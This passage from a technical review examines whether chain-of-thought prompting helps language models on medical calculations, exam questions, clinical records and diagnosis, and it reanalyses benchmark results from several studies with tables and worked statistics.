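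The errors also suggest that recalling formulas and rules was a problem. With zero-shot CoT, 35% of all GPT-4's answers failed because of a wrong formula or rule, 19% because of a wrong value from the note and 8% because of wrong arithmetic. With a solved example, these shares were 20%, 13% and 16%. Arithmetic errors doubled, but the researchers counted only the earliest error in each answer, so as more answers had the right formula, more could be counted as arithmetic errors. GPT-4 classified the errors itself, and a manual check of 200 found that it was 89% accurate.

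The cholesterol case is one of the arithmetic errors. GPT-4 wrote the correct formula with the correct values but gave 142 instead of 128. It never wrote down the intermediate result of 77, so it still did the whole calculation in one step. In an extraction error, GPT-4 checked a patient against a rule for clots in the lungs and said the note didn't mention any, although the note described a scan showing them.

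The size of a model also matters. Mistral 7B, a small model, improved only from 9.8% to 10.8% with zero-shot CoT.

The 2026 audit *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* tested the role of recall more directly. Putting the calculator's specification in the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7 from about 52% to 81–85%. Scores on the benchmark therefore depend heavily on whether a model remembers the formulas, and a hospital could avoid much of that problem by supplying them.

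Many of the original reference answers are wrong, so small differences in the table are unreliable. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release of the benchmark, and that release would be a better basis for repeating the comparison.

### Knowledge and reasoning questions in medical exams

Thapa and colleagues sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy". They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on most of MedXpertQA, a difficult set of about 2,450 questions that experts had already labelled this way. They then used the model to label the other sets.

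The classifier matched the experts' labels on 81% of 100 held-out questions. A separate medical expert matched them on 79%, so the classifier did about as well as a person, but the distinction between reasoning-heavy and other questions is blurry. A simple formula based only on the question's word count reached 72%, which suggests that the "reasoning-heavy" label partly reflects length.

The classifier labelled 32.8% of all questions as reasoning-heavy, but the share varied widely:

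| Benchmark | Reasoning-heavy questions |
|---|---|
| MedBullets | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 4.2% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions, and MedBullets appears twice, once with four answer options and once with five.

All the leading models in Thapa and colleagues' study scored lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge questions. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on knowledge and 58.5% on reasoning, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%. The researchers interpret the gap as a weakness in medical reasoning.

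Much of the gap comes from MedXpertQA, which supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. GPT-4o scored 26% on it. Recalculating from the published scores without MedXpertQA gives GPT-4o about 78% on knowledge questions and 81% on reasoning questions. The original gap therefore mainly reflects how hard MedXpertQA is on both kinds of question.

The study also tested CoT on two small models from 2024, and the result contradicts the simple hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points on knowledge questions and only 4.7 on reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.0 and 0.7. The results for Llama on individual benchmarks are mixed:

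| Benchmark | Knowledge questions, direct → CoT | Reasoning questions, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.0% → 70.7% | 52.6% → 60.7% |
| MedMCQA | 46.9% → 58.9% | 50.1% → 60.2% |
| MMLU, health and biology | 54.4% → 60.6% | 52.0% → 65.4% |
| PubMedQA | 76.7% → 77.2% | 81.0% → 83.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.5% → 16.1% | 14.0% → 13.8% |

MedXpertQA distorts this comparison too. Without it, Llama gained about nine points on knowledge questions and eight on reasoning questions. CoT seems to have helped both types about equally, and the benchmark a question came from appears to have mattered more than whether it was labeled knowledge or reasoning.

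Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Sampling 64 answers from Llama without the CoT instruction and taking the most common one raised its overall score by 1.6 points, compared with 7.2 points for a single chain of thought.

Llama could be reasoning without being asked, which would hide some of the benefit of step-by-step prompting on reasoning questions. Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to write long "direct" answers when a mathematics question was harder. If Llama did the same with long patient cases, its direct answers would already include some reasoning, and the measured gain from prompting for it would be too small. Counting the tokens in the direct answers to each type of question would test this.

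### How reasoning can help recall

It is less obvious why reasoning should help with a question like the one about selenium. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this by turning built-in reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked the models 2,000 general factual questions, most of which required only one fact. Reasoning improved every model's results. They found no evidence that complex questions gained more than simple ones, although they had few complex questions to compare.

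They identified two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit in 2022 when they had an older model write a row of dots, so the effect may depend on how developers train the model.

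The other mechanism is that related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. For the livestock question, a model might first write that the disease affects grazing animals and that some plants take up a toxic element from the soil, which makes "selenium" more probable. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Putting the rest in a prompt with reasoning turned off recovered most of the benefit. When the reasoning contained false facts, however, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

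*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and checked whether each of 13 models could supply the fact when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They then asked four questions about each fact, and counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

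Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Neither study used medical questions, but their results could plausibly explain the gains on knowledge questions in MedQA and MedMCQA. The effect may be larger when a model has to name a disease without answer options. Calderon and colleagues found that when models failed to produce an answer themselves, they could often recognise it in a multiple-choice list.

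### When the prompt contains the evidence

PubMedQA questions don't fit neatly into either the knowledge-heavy or the reasoning-heavy category. Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled 96% of them as knowledge-heavy, but the prompt includes the research abstract, so the model mainly has to read the findings and judge what they support. CoT raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall PubMedQA score by only 0.6 points, compared with about 12 on MedQA and MedMCQA.

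*Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs* (Le, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on PubMedQA before and after fine-tuning on the PubMedQA training questions. Each cell gives accuracy with direct answering, then with CoT.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% → 62.0% | 71.4% → 72.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% → 78.4% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
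| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% → 67.6% | 71.0% → 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.8% → 72.8% | 68.8% → 67.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of two of the four original models. After fine-tuning, each model's scores with and without it were within 1.4 points of each other. Fine-tuning with direct answers raised all four scores, so it was more dependable than chain-of-thought prompting.

The prompts make the result harder to interpret. The CoT prompt included instructions to think step by step and to give only a letter as the final response, which may have led some models to skip the written reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the fine-tuning examples included reasoning.

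### Letting the model decide whether to reason

If only some questions need reasoning, a model could save time by skipping it on the rest. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call Selective CoT, in *To Reason or Not to*. They prompted the model to decide whether a question requires reasoning. If it does, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and otherwise it answers directly.

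They compared Selective CoT with ordinary CoT on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the result for ordinary CoT, then for Selective CoT.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Tokens (thousands) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA, Llama | 70.9% → 68.0% | 136 → 137 | 45 → 36 |
| HeadQA, Qwen | 66.0% → 71.7% | 93 → 76 | 43 → 35 |
| MedQA, Llama | 64.7% → 64.0% | 1,035 → 954 | 318 → 225 |
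| MedQA, Qwen | 57.1% → 54.6% | 637 → 547 | 308 → 259 |
| MedMCQA, Llama | 58.3% → 56.7% | 2,184 → 2,113 | 752 → 556 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen | 52.5% → 52.7% | 1,501 → 1,149 | 701 → 538 |
| PubMedQA, Llama | 74.8% → 72.8% | 357 → 381 | 77 → 67 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen | 73.2% → 72.8% | 207 → 111 | 99 → 55 |

Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 2.9 percentage points. The paper reports relative changes, so Qwen's loss of 2.5 points on MedQA appears as a 4.4% drop. Qwen's gain on HeadQA could easily be chance, since it amounts to 14 questions on a test of only 244.

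The savings also vary by model. Qwen used 14–47% fewer tokens, while Llama used at most 8% fewer, and used more on HeadQA and PubMedQA. Llama's running time still fell on every test. On MedMCQA it fell by 26% with only 3% fewer tokens, so shorter answers cannot explain most of the time saved. Zhan and colleagues note that running time depends on hardware and system load, and that token counts are the steadier measure.

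Given the choice, Qwen saved more tokens on MedMCQA, which consists mostly of knowledge questions, than on MedQA, as the hypothesis predicts, but Llama saved more on MedQA. This casts doubt on the idea that a model able to reason can also tell when it needs to.

The main comparison has no direct-answering baseline, so it cannot show whether Selective CoT is better than never reasoning. Thapa and colleagues tested direct answering with the same Llama model, which allows a rough comparison. Direct answering scored 52.4% on MedQA and 47.2% on MedMCQA, far below Selective CoT's 64.0% and 56.7%. On PubMedQA it scored 76.9%, above both of Zhan and colleagues' results for Llama. The prompts and some test questions differed, but direct answering may well be the better choice for that model on PubMedQA.

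In *MedCoG* (2026), a structured form of CoT clearly beat direct answering on hard medical questions. On the full question set, skipping the reasoning for simple questions gave higher accuracy than always using it. The paper suggests that forcing a model to break down an easy question can introduce complications that the question doesn't have.

Zhan and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-7B to reason for set lengths, from about 100 to 600 words in steps of 100. Accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words and then declined. The peak is approximate because they located it by fitting a quadratic curve to these few points, and they ran the full range of lengths on only this one small model. The result supports including a short-reasoning prompt among the baselines, since a long chain of thought may not be the strongest version of CoT for exam questions.

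## Why does step-by-step reasoning often lower scores on patient records?

Unlike exam questions, which are short and cleanly written, patient records are long and full of abbreviations. The task is often to find something in the text rather than to recall a fact or derive an answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of prompts on such records in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' average scores, usually by a few points. The loss is consistent, but its cause is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

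### 95 models on 87 tasks

The tasks come from *BRIDGE*, a collection by the same group (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It turns 59 existing datasets into 87 tasks in nine languages, with about 138,000 test items. Sixty-eight of the tasks use health records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include predicting whether a patient will die, extracting drug doses, assigning diagnostic codes and summarising notes.

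The direct prompt told the model to return its answer in a set format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The CoT prompt asked for a step-by-step solution in the same format, with the instruction "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". Neither prompt included examples.

The score depends on the task:

- When the model chooses a label, such as a diagnosis from a list, the score is accuracy.
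- When it extracts items from a note, the score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are right) and recall (the share of reference items that the model found).
- When it writes free text, the score is ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences the answer shares with a reference text.

Extraction is strict. From "no fever", a model might have to produce "Entity: fever, Type: symptom, Status: absent", and an entry with the wrong status earns nothing. Suppose the reference has four entries, and the model lists five, of which three are fully correct. Then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and

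F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

A model's overall score is the plain average of its 87 task scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also includes the BRIDGE paper's results for a third prompt, which contained five randomly chosen examples without reasoning.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
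| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (August 2025) | 34.1 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| MedGemma 4B (May 2025) | 29.4 | 28.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 29.0 | 29.4 | 43.5 |
| BioMistral-7B (February 2024) | 20.4 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

Before rounding, Gemini lost 1.6 points with CoT, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5. The paper reports that 82 models lost points and 13 gained between 0.1 and 2.2. However, its appendix lists 97 models, of which 83 lost points, 13 gained and one stayed the same. The average loss was about 2.3 points. MedGemma 4B lost 5.7 points on exam questions but only 0.9 on patient records.

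Each overall score has a margin of error of about ±0.8 points, so most of the gains could be chance. However, the three newest non-reasoning models, all Qwen models from July to September 2025, improved, and one of them had the largest gain in the study, 2.2 points. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, but the result for older models may not hold for newer ones.

Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and ran them on four large open models. CoT lowered the score in every case, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so the wording of the original prompt does not explain the loss.

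The five examples made much more difference than CoT did. They raised the scores of 91 of 95 models, 64 of them by more than a fifth. On these tasks, few-shot prompting is clearly the baseline a new method should have to beat. The CoT study did not test few-shot prompting or self-consistency, and neither paper tested examples with written reasoning.

The choice of prompt also affects the benchmark's best-known score. The news release *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind BRIDGE, contrasts a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8 on BRIDGE. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 with direct answering, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 55.5 with five examples. Even an excellent model would fall well short of 100, because a good summary gets a lower ROUGE score when its wording differs from the reference.

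### Do weaker models lose more?

Wu and colleagues conclude that CoT lowers scores less for more capable models. They ranked 95 models by their direct score, divided them into five groups of 19 and averaged the relative loss in each group. A straight line fits the five averages with an R² of 0.973, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line.

The same published results look different in points:

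| Group, by direct score | Average relative loss | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest | 9.9% | 1.9 |

Strong and weak models lost about the same number of points. The relative losses in the table are larger for weaker models mainly because those models started with lower scores. A two-point loss is 5% of a score of 40 but 10% of a score of 20.

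Averaging also hides how much individual models differ. In the strongest group, one Qwen3 model lost 0.9% and another lost 16.0%. In the third group, results ranged from a gain of 6.3% to a loss of 26.4%. Fitting the line to the 95 individual models instead of the five averages gives an R² of about 0.03. A model's group therefore barely predicts how much CoT will change its score, so a hospital would have to test its own model.

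### Four proposed causes

The researchers first examined whether the length of the written reasoning might explain the lower scores. For each of four models, they sorted the answers on each task into ten equal groups by the number of words of reasoning, then compared the CoT and direct scores on the same items in each group. GPT-4o's relative loss from CoT grew from roughly 5% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

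Comparing the same items helps because a model tends to write more about a hard case, but it doesn't show that the extra words caused the errors. Some cases may be especially hard to reason about in writing, and those could produce both long chains and wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem on exam questions by telling the model how much to write, but nobody did that here. The BRIDGE paper also found the opposite pattern between models. Among large models released in 2025, those that wrote more under the CoT prompt scored higher on English classification tasks. Longer chains may therefore be associated with wrong answers within a model, even though models that write more don't necessarily score lower.

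The second proposed cause is reasoning that drifts away from the note. A program called cTAKES picked out the medical concepts in each note (*N*) and in the model's reasoning (*R*), and the researchers calculated

coverage = |*R* ∩ *N*| / |*N*| and overlap = |*R* ∩ *N*| / |*R* ∪ *N*|.

Suppose a note on the thyroid patient contains five concepts: palpitations, tremor, weight loss, a tender neck and low iodine uptake. The reasoning includes the first three and adds Graves' disease. Coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Overlap is 3/6, or 50%, because the note and the reasoning together contain six concepts.

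CoT lowered scores less when coverage and overlap were high, which fits the idea that reasoning is safer when it stays close to the patient's findings. However, scores for direct answers, which contain no written reasoning, also rose with both measures, so high coverage and overlap must partly mark easier cases. In diagnosis tasks, naming the correct disease in the reasoning also lowers overlap just as much as naming a wrong one, if the note mentions neither.

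Third, the researchers compared the words in reasoning chains that led to right and wrong answers, excluding words that also appeared in the input. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) and "pft" (pulmonary function test) were more common in chains that led to wrong answers, while names of diseases and treatments were more common in those that led to right ones.

This is weak evidence that numbers make CoT fail. The comparison pools many tasks, and those involving doses and laboratory values may be harder. It also has no direct-answering condition, so it cannot show whether the model would have done better on the same items without CoT. On MedCalc-Bench, where every question requires numbers from a patient note, CoT nearly doubled GPT-4's accuracy.

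To examine the last explanation, invented or missing facts, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to evaluate the reasoning of four models on three hard tasks, one predicting death and two diagnosing disease from hospital records. o3 marked each chain for hallucination (a claim that the note or medical knowledge does not support), omission (a relevant fact left out) and incompleteness (reasoning that stops early or does not justify the answer). The last column shows each model's average loss in score on all 87 tasks.

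| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Loss with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0 points |
| MeLLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 points |

GPT-4o lost the most, although it had only a third as many hallucinations as the two general open models. If these errors caused most of the loss, it should have lost the least. The comparison is rough because the error rates come from three tasks and the losses from 87. MeLLaMA's figures suggest that it rarely wrote a usable chain of thought, in which case its loss has little to do with the quality of its reasoning.

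A clinical expert checked the judge on a random sample of 200 and confirmed 97.2% of the hallucinations the judge had flagged, 97.8% of the omissions and all of the incomplete chains. These percentages are positive predictive values, which measure how often a flag is right but not how many errors the judge missed. For example, a judge that flagged 36 hallucinations, 35 of them real, would score 97.2% even if it had missed another 65. The true error rates could therefore be higher than those in the table.

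The expert also noticed that models treated conditions from the patient's past as current. This mistake is typical of records because a note may mention a pneumonia from years ago next to today's cough, whereas an exam question usually includes only relevant details.

### Reasoning helped when the model did it separately

The BRIDGE paper labels 34 of the models as reasoning models, so their direct answers already involved reasoning. The CoT prompt still lowered their scores by about 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the other models.

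The researchers ran eight Qwen3 models, all from April 2025, with built-in thinking mode both off and on. Each cell gives the overall score with the direct prompt, then with the CoT prompt.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15.2 → 16.6 | 20.4 → 18.9 |
| 1.7B | 22.0 → 22.8 | 26.3 → 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.3 → 33.2 | 38.5 → 37.0 |
| 8B | 33.9 → 33.3 | 40.0 → 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 → 34.6 | 40.2 → 37.1 |
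| 30B | 36.2 → 36.9 | 40.9 → 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 → 38.0 | 41.6 → 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, turning thinking on raised every model's score by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Reasoning before answering therefore helped on the same patient records where the CoT prompt usually lowered scores. This is evidence against the idea that clinical text is unsuited to step-by-step reasoning.

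Reasoning quality may explain part of the difference, since the developers trained the thinking mode to produce useful reasoning. But it does not explain the right-hand column, where the models had already reasoned about the case and the request for a written analysis still lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.5 to 6.5 points. The 32B model lost 6.5 points in both modes. Writing an analysis and a formatted result in one answer seems to have lowered scores, apart from any fault in the reasoning.

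### How unreadable answers could lower the score

Answer format is one likely cause of the lower scores. A separate program for each task extracted the result from the model's output. When the program could not parse a label, it substituted a random one, and when it could not parse an extraction or a summary, it recorded an empty answer.

Suppose that the CoT prompt makes an extra 10% of answers unreadable, spread evenly over easy and hard items. On a yes-or-no task with 70% accuracy, random labels for those answers would lower the score to

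0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%.

On an extraction task where precision and recall are both 45%, the empty answers would cut recall to 40.5% and F1 to 42.6%. This loss of about two points is close to the average loss in the study, and it would occur even if the reasoning itself did no harm.

An increase of that size is plausible, since CoT made about a quarter of Qwen2.5-72B's answers unreadable in Khalid and colleagues' test on research abstracts. Wu and colleagues calculated the share of readable answers for each model and prompt in BRIDGE, and report that it was low for several smaller and medical models. The CoT study does not recalculate the losses without the unreadable answers. Its analysis of medical concepts included only models with more than 90% readable answers under CoT, but as the example shows, an unreadable share of almost 10% could still matter.

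The type of task probably matters too. CoT could help a model weigh the evidence for a diagnosis but make it worse at listing many entities, each with its type and status. The BRIDGE paper charts the three prompts by task type for 12 models, but the tables in its appendix break down only the direct scores. In those tables, the best model scored 87.6 at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, 49.4 at extracting named entities and 9.9 at assigning codes, so a single average is a poor guide to performance in any one use.

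The tables by language also cover only direct answering, so they don't show whether CoT did equal harm in all nine languages. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* found that the effect of CoT differed by language. Across 13 models, CoT lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice vaccine questions from 84.8% to 77.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from Spanish, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 70.6%. In Chinese it fell only from 79.9% to 78.2%, and in English it rose from 85.0% to 86.1%. A 20-point drop in one language suggests a fault in the Spanish prompts or in how a program read the answers, rather than a general weakness of CoT.

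### Surgical complications: a study in which CoT helped

In December 2025, Gao, Zhao and colleagues reported the opposite result on real hospital records in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*. Their models read a patient's notes, abnormal laboratory results and scan reports after an operation, then had to list any of 22 complications, such as pneumonia or a leaking bowel join, and grade the severity of each. The prompt included diagnostic criteria for all 22.

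The model returned its findings in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read reliably. In the basic version, the fields held only the complications and their grades. The CoT version added a "think" field, which the model filled in first with its diagnostic reasoning.

The think field raised the non-reasoning models' F1 scores by improving both precision and recall, and several of the increases had *p* < 0.001. Reasoning models had only small, non-significant gains, just as o3-mini had gained little on MedCalc-Bench.

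The study is much smaller than BRIDGE. The researchers compared models on 146 patients from one Chinese hospital and kept another 102 from a second hospital for later checks. They ran every case five times. Three physicians settled the reference diagnoses by majority vote after reviewing the experts' and the models' initial findings. Including the models' findings could favour the models in a comparison with doctors, but it is less clear that it would favour one prompt over another.

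| | Wu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 87 tasks of eight types | Find and grade 22 complications |
| Guidance in the prompt | Short task instructions | Diagnostic criteria for every complication |
| Place of the reasoning | Free text before the formatted result | Its own field in the output |
| Runs per case | One, mostly at temperature zero | Five, at temperature 0.6 |
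| Languages | Nine | Chinese |
| Effect on non-reasoning models | Usually a loss | Significant gains |

Record length is unlikely to explain the difference. Prompts in the surgical study averaged about 6,800 tokens at the first hospital, and DeepSeek-R1's F1 score held steady from the shortest quarter of cases to the longest.

Two other differences seem more important. First, the criteria gave the models something definite to reason with. A model deciding whether a patient had kidney injury can compare the creatinine results with a stated threshold, much as a formula in the prompt helps with clinical calculation. Second, the separate field kept the reasoning apart from the answer, as a built-in thinking mode does. Taveekitworachai and colleagues' exam results are consistent with this second explanation, since most of the small MedGemma model's drop in score with CoT disappeared when it no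 longer had to end its reasoning with a letter.

Small models also struggled to apply 22 sets of criteria at once, so Gao and colleagues asked about one complication at a time, in 22 separate calls. This raised the F1 scores of four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, by 0.19 to 0.24, while the scores of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, barely changed. At the second hospital, separate questions and fine-tuning on 100 cases together raised the 4B model's score from 0.28 to 0.64, near the human experts' 0.69. Most of that gain came from splitting up the task, which required sending the whole record 22 times.

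No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time. Researchers could start with the BRIDGE diagnosis tasks, running the same models with and without a separate reasoning field, and with and without diagnostic criteria, and reporting the unreadable answers for each version. If adding the field alone removed the loss in scores, the output format would be the main cause. If the loss remained until the criteria were added, the models probably lacked the definitions they needed to reason well.

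## Do prompts modelled on physicians' reasoning improve diagnosis?

The prompt in the surgical study gave the models criteria for each complication but did not tell them how to reason. Other researchers have told models to work through a case the way doctors are taught to. In most comparisons, these prompts have been about as accurate as simply asking the model to think step by step. A few have done better, but either against a weak baseline or by a margin close to what chance could produce.

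Researchers also use such prompts because a doctor can read the reasoning and check it. This benefit needs separate evidence, because reasoning can be persuasive without helping the reader or showing how the model reached its answer.

### What the prompts ask for

Physician-style prompts specify the reasoning steps, whereas a plain CoT prompt lets the model choose them. The table shows six versions, with invented outputs for the thyroid case.

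| Instruction | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| List a differential diagnosis (the candidate explanations), then choose | "This could be Graves' disease, toxic goitre, thyroiditis or panic disorder. Almost no iodine uptake points to thyroiditis." |
| Take one finding at a time, adding and dropping candidates | "Weight loss and palpitations: add Graves' disease. Tender neck after a cold: add thyroiditis. Almost no iodine uptake: drop Graves' disease." |
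| Match the findings to known patterns | "A recent infection, a tender neck and low uptake are typical of subacute thyroiditis." |
| Explain the mechanism | "An inflamed gland leaks stored hormone and stops taking up iodine." |
| Update probabilities | "Thyroiditis starts at 10%. The tender neck raises it to 50%, and the low uptake to 95%." |
| Summarise the case first | "History: recent cold. Examination: tender neck. Imaging: almost no iodine uptake." A second answer then gives the diagnosis. |

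The probability version imitates Bayes' rule, which can be written as

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. If a tender neck is nine times as common in people with thyroiditis, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. The result is only as accurate as the likelihood ratios, which the model has to recall or guess.

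### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate four styles of reasoning

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known test in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They removed the answer options from MedQA questions that asked for a diagnosis, so the model had to name the disease. Each prompt contained two solved cases with explanations in the reasoning style being tested. Two blinded physicians graded every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

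| Prompt | GPT-3.5, 518 questions | GPT-4, 498 questions | GPT-4, difference from ordinary CoT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT | 46% | 76% | |
| Known patterns | 48% | 77% | −3.6 to +5.2 points |
| Mechanism | 40% | 78% | −2.4 to +5.6 points |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% | −2.3 to +6.7 points |
| Probabilities | 42% | 72% | −9.1 to +1.2 points |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse when it had to list a differential diagnosis or explain the mechanism. GPT-4 could write in all four styles without a significant change in accuracy, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a gain of several points from some of the prompts.

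The researchers developed the prompts by testing them on GPT-3.5, so other wordings might have suited GPT-4 better. In those tests, prompts did better when they encouraged step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps. Prompts built on one style did better than prompts that combined styles.

The result for probabilities is hard to interpret, because the solved cases GPT-4 was given in that prompt are poor examples of Bayesian reasoning. In one, small spots of bleeding in the skin raise the probability of a fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 105, which the example neither states nor justifies. The other case contains a mistake. Its last calculation gives a 55% probability of a heart attack, but the example then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack.

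Savage and colleagues also gave GPT-4 about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 38% correctly with ordinary CoT and 34% with the differential prompt, a difference of −4.2 points (95% interval −11.4 to +2.1).

The researchers suggest three possible reasons why GPT-4 did not benefit. Its reasoning may differ from a doctor's, it may have reached an answer in its own way and then written an explanation in the requested style, or it may already have extracted as much as it could from the case descriptions. The journal case results are evidence against the last explanation, since a score of 38% left far more room for improvement and the differential prompt still did not help.

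### Adding one finding at a time

Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024), in *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs*, tested a prompt that has the model consider the findings in order and revise its list of candidates after each one. Medical professionals wrote the prompt's five worked examples. On two Llama 2 models from 2023, the researchers compared it with a five-example prompt adapted from Liévin and colleagues, which has the model accept or reject each answer option in turn. Each table cell gives the result with the older prompt, then with the new one.

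| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,273 multiple-choice questions, accuracy | 41% → 40.6% | 52% → 50% |
| 500 questions without options, approved by raters | 56% → 83% | 84% → 87% |
| 25 cases from practising clinicians, approved by raters | 90% → 88% | 86% → 82% |

The small model's 27-point gain is by far the largest in this line of research, but the comparison favoured the new prompt because the older one was designed to eliminate answer options, which the researchers had removed. They also did not report results for a plain CoT prompt with equally good examples, so the gain could come from better examples rather than from working through the findings in order.

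The raters, eight final-year medical students, may also have been generous. They marked whether they agreed with the reasoning and the answer, and they approved 83% of the small model's answers to open questions, although the same model chose the right option only about 41% of the time when given the options. Producing an answer is normally harder than picking it from a list, so the ratings probably measured plausibility as well as correctness.

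### Summarising the case first

Doctors often organise a patient's history under standard headings before they interpret it. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, had the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same with 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, given as text.

The baseline was a zero-shot CoT prompt, not direct answering. It asked the model to work step by step from a differential diagnosis to the most likely disease. In the two-step method, the model first sorted the case into a summary with 12 headings, such as family history, medications and imaging findings, and then received almost the same diagnostic prompt. A third condition gave it the summary without the original text.

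| Method | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 56.5% | 66.5% |
| Summary, then diagnosis | 60.6% | 70.5% |
| Summary without the original text | 56.2% | 65.5% |

In one case, a patient with a past skin disorder developed neurological symptoms. Claude's diagnosis with the baseline prompt was Behçet's disease affecting the brain. The two-step method produced the correct diagnosis, neuro-Sweet disease, and its output included the point that Behçet's disease was less likely because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers.

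The evidence for the improved first diagnosis is borderline. Only the two-step method was right in 27 cases, and only the baseline was right in 14, so

χ² = (27 − 14)² / (27 + 14) = 4.1,

which gives the published *p* of 0.042. The exact version of the test gives 0.060 and the mid-*p* version 0.044. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 7.9 points. For the top three diagnoses, the split was 18 to 5, which is firmer evidence.

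The summary alone did no better than the baseline, so it helped only when the model also had the original text. The headings may have helped, but the two-step method also used an extra model call and presented the case twice. Sonoda and colleagues did not test an unstructured summary or a second reading of the same text, either of which would have shown whether the headings mattered.

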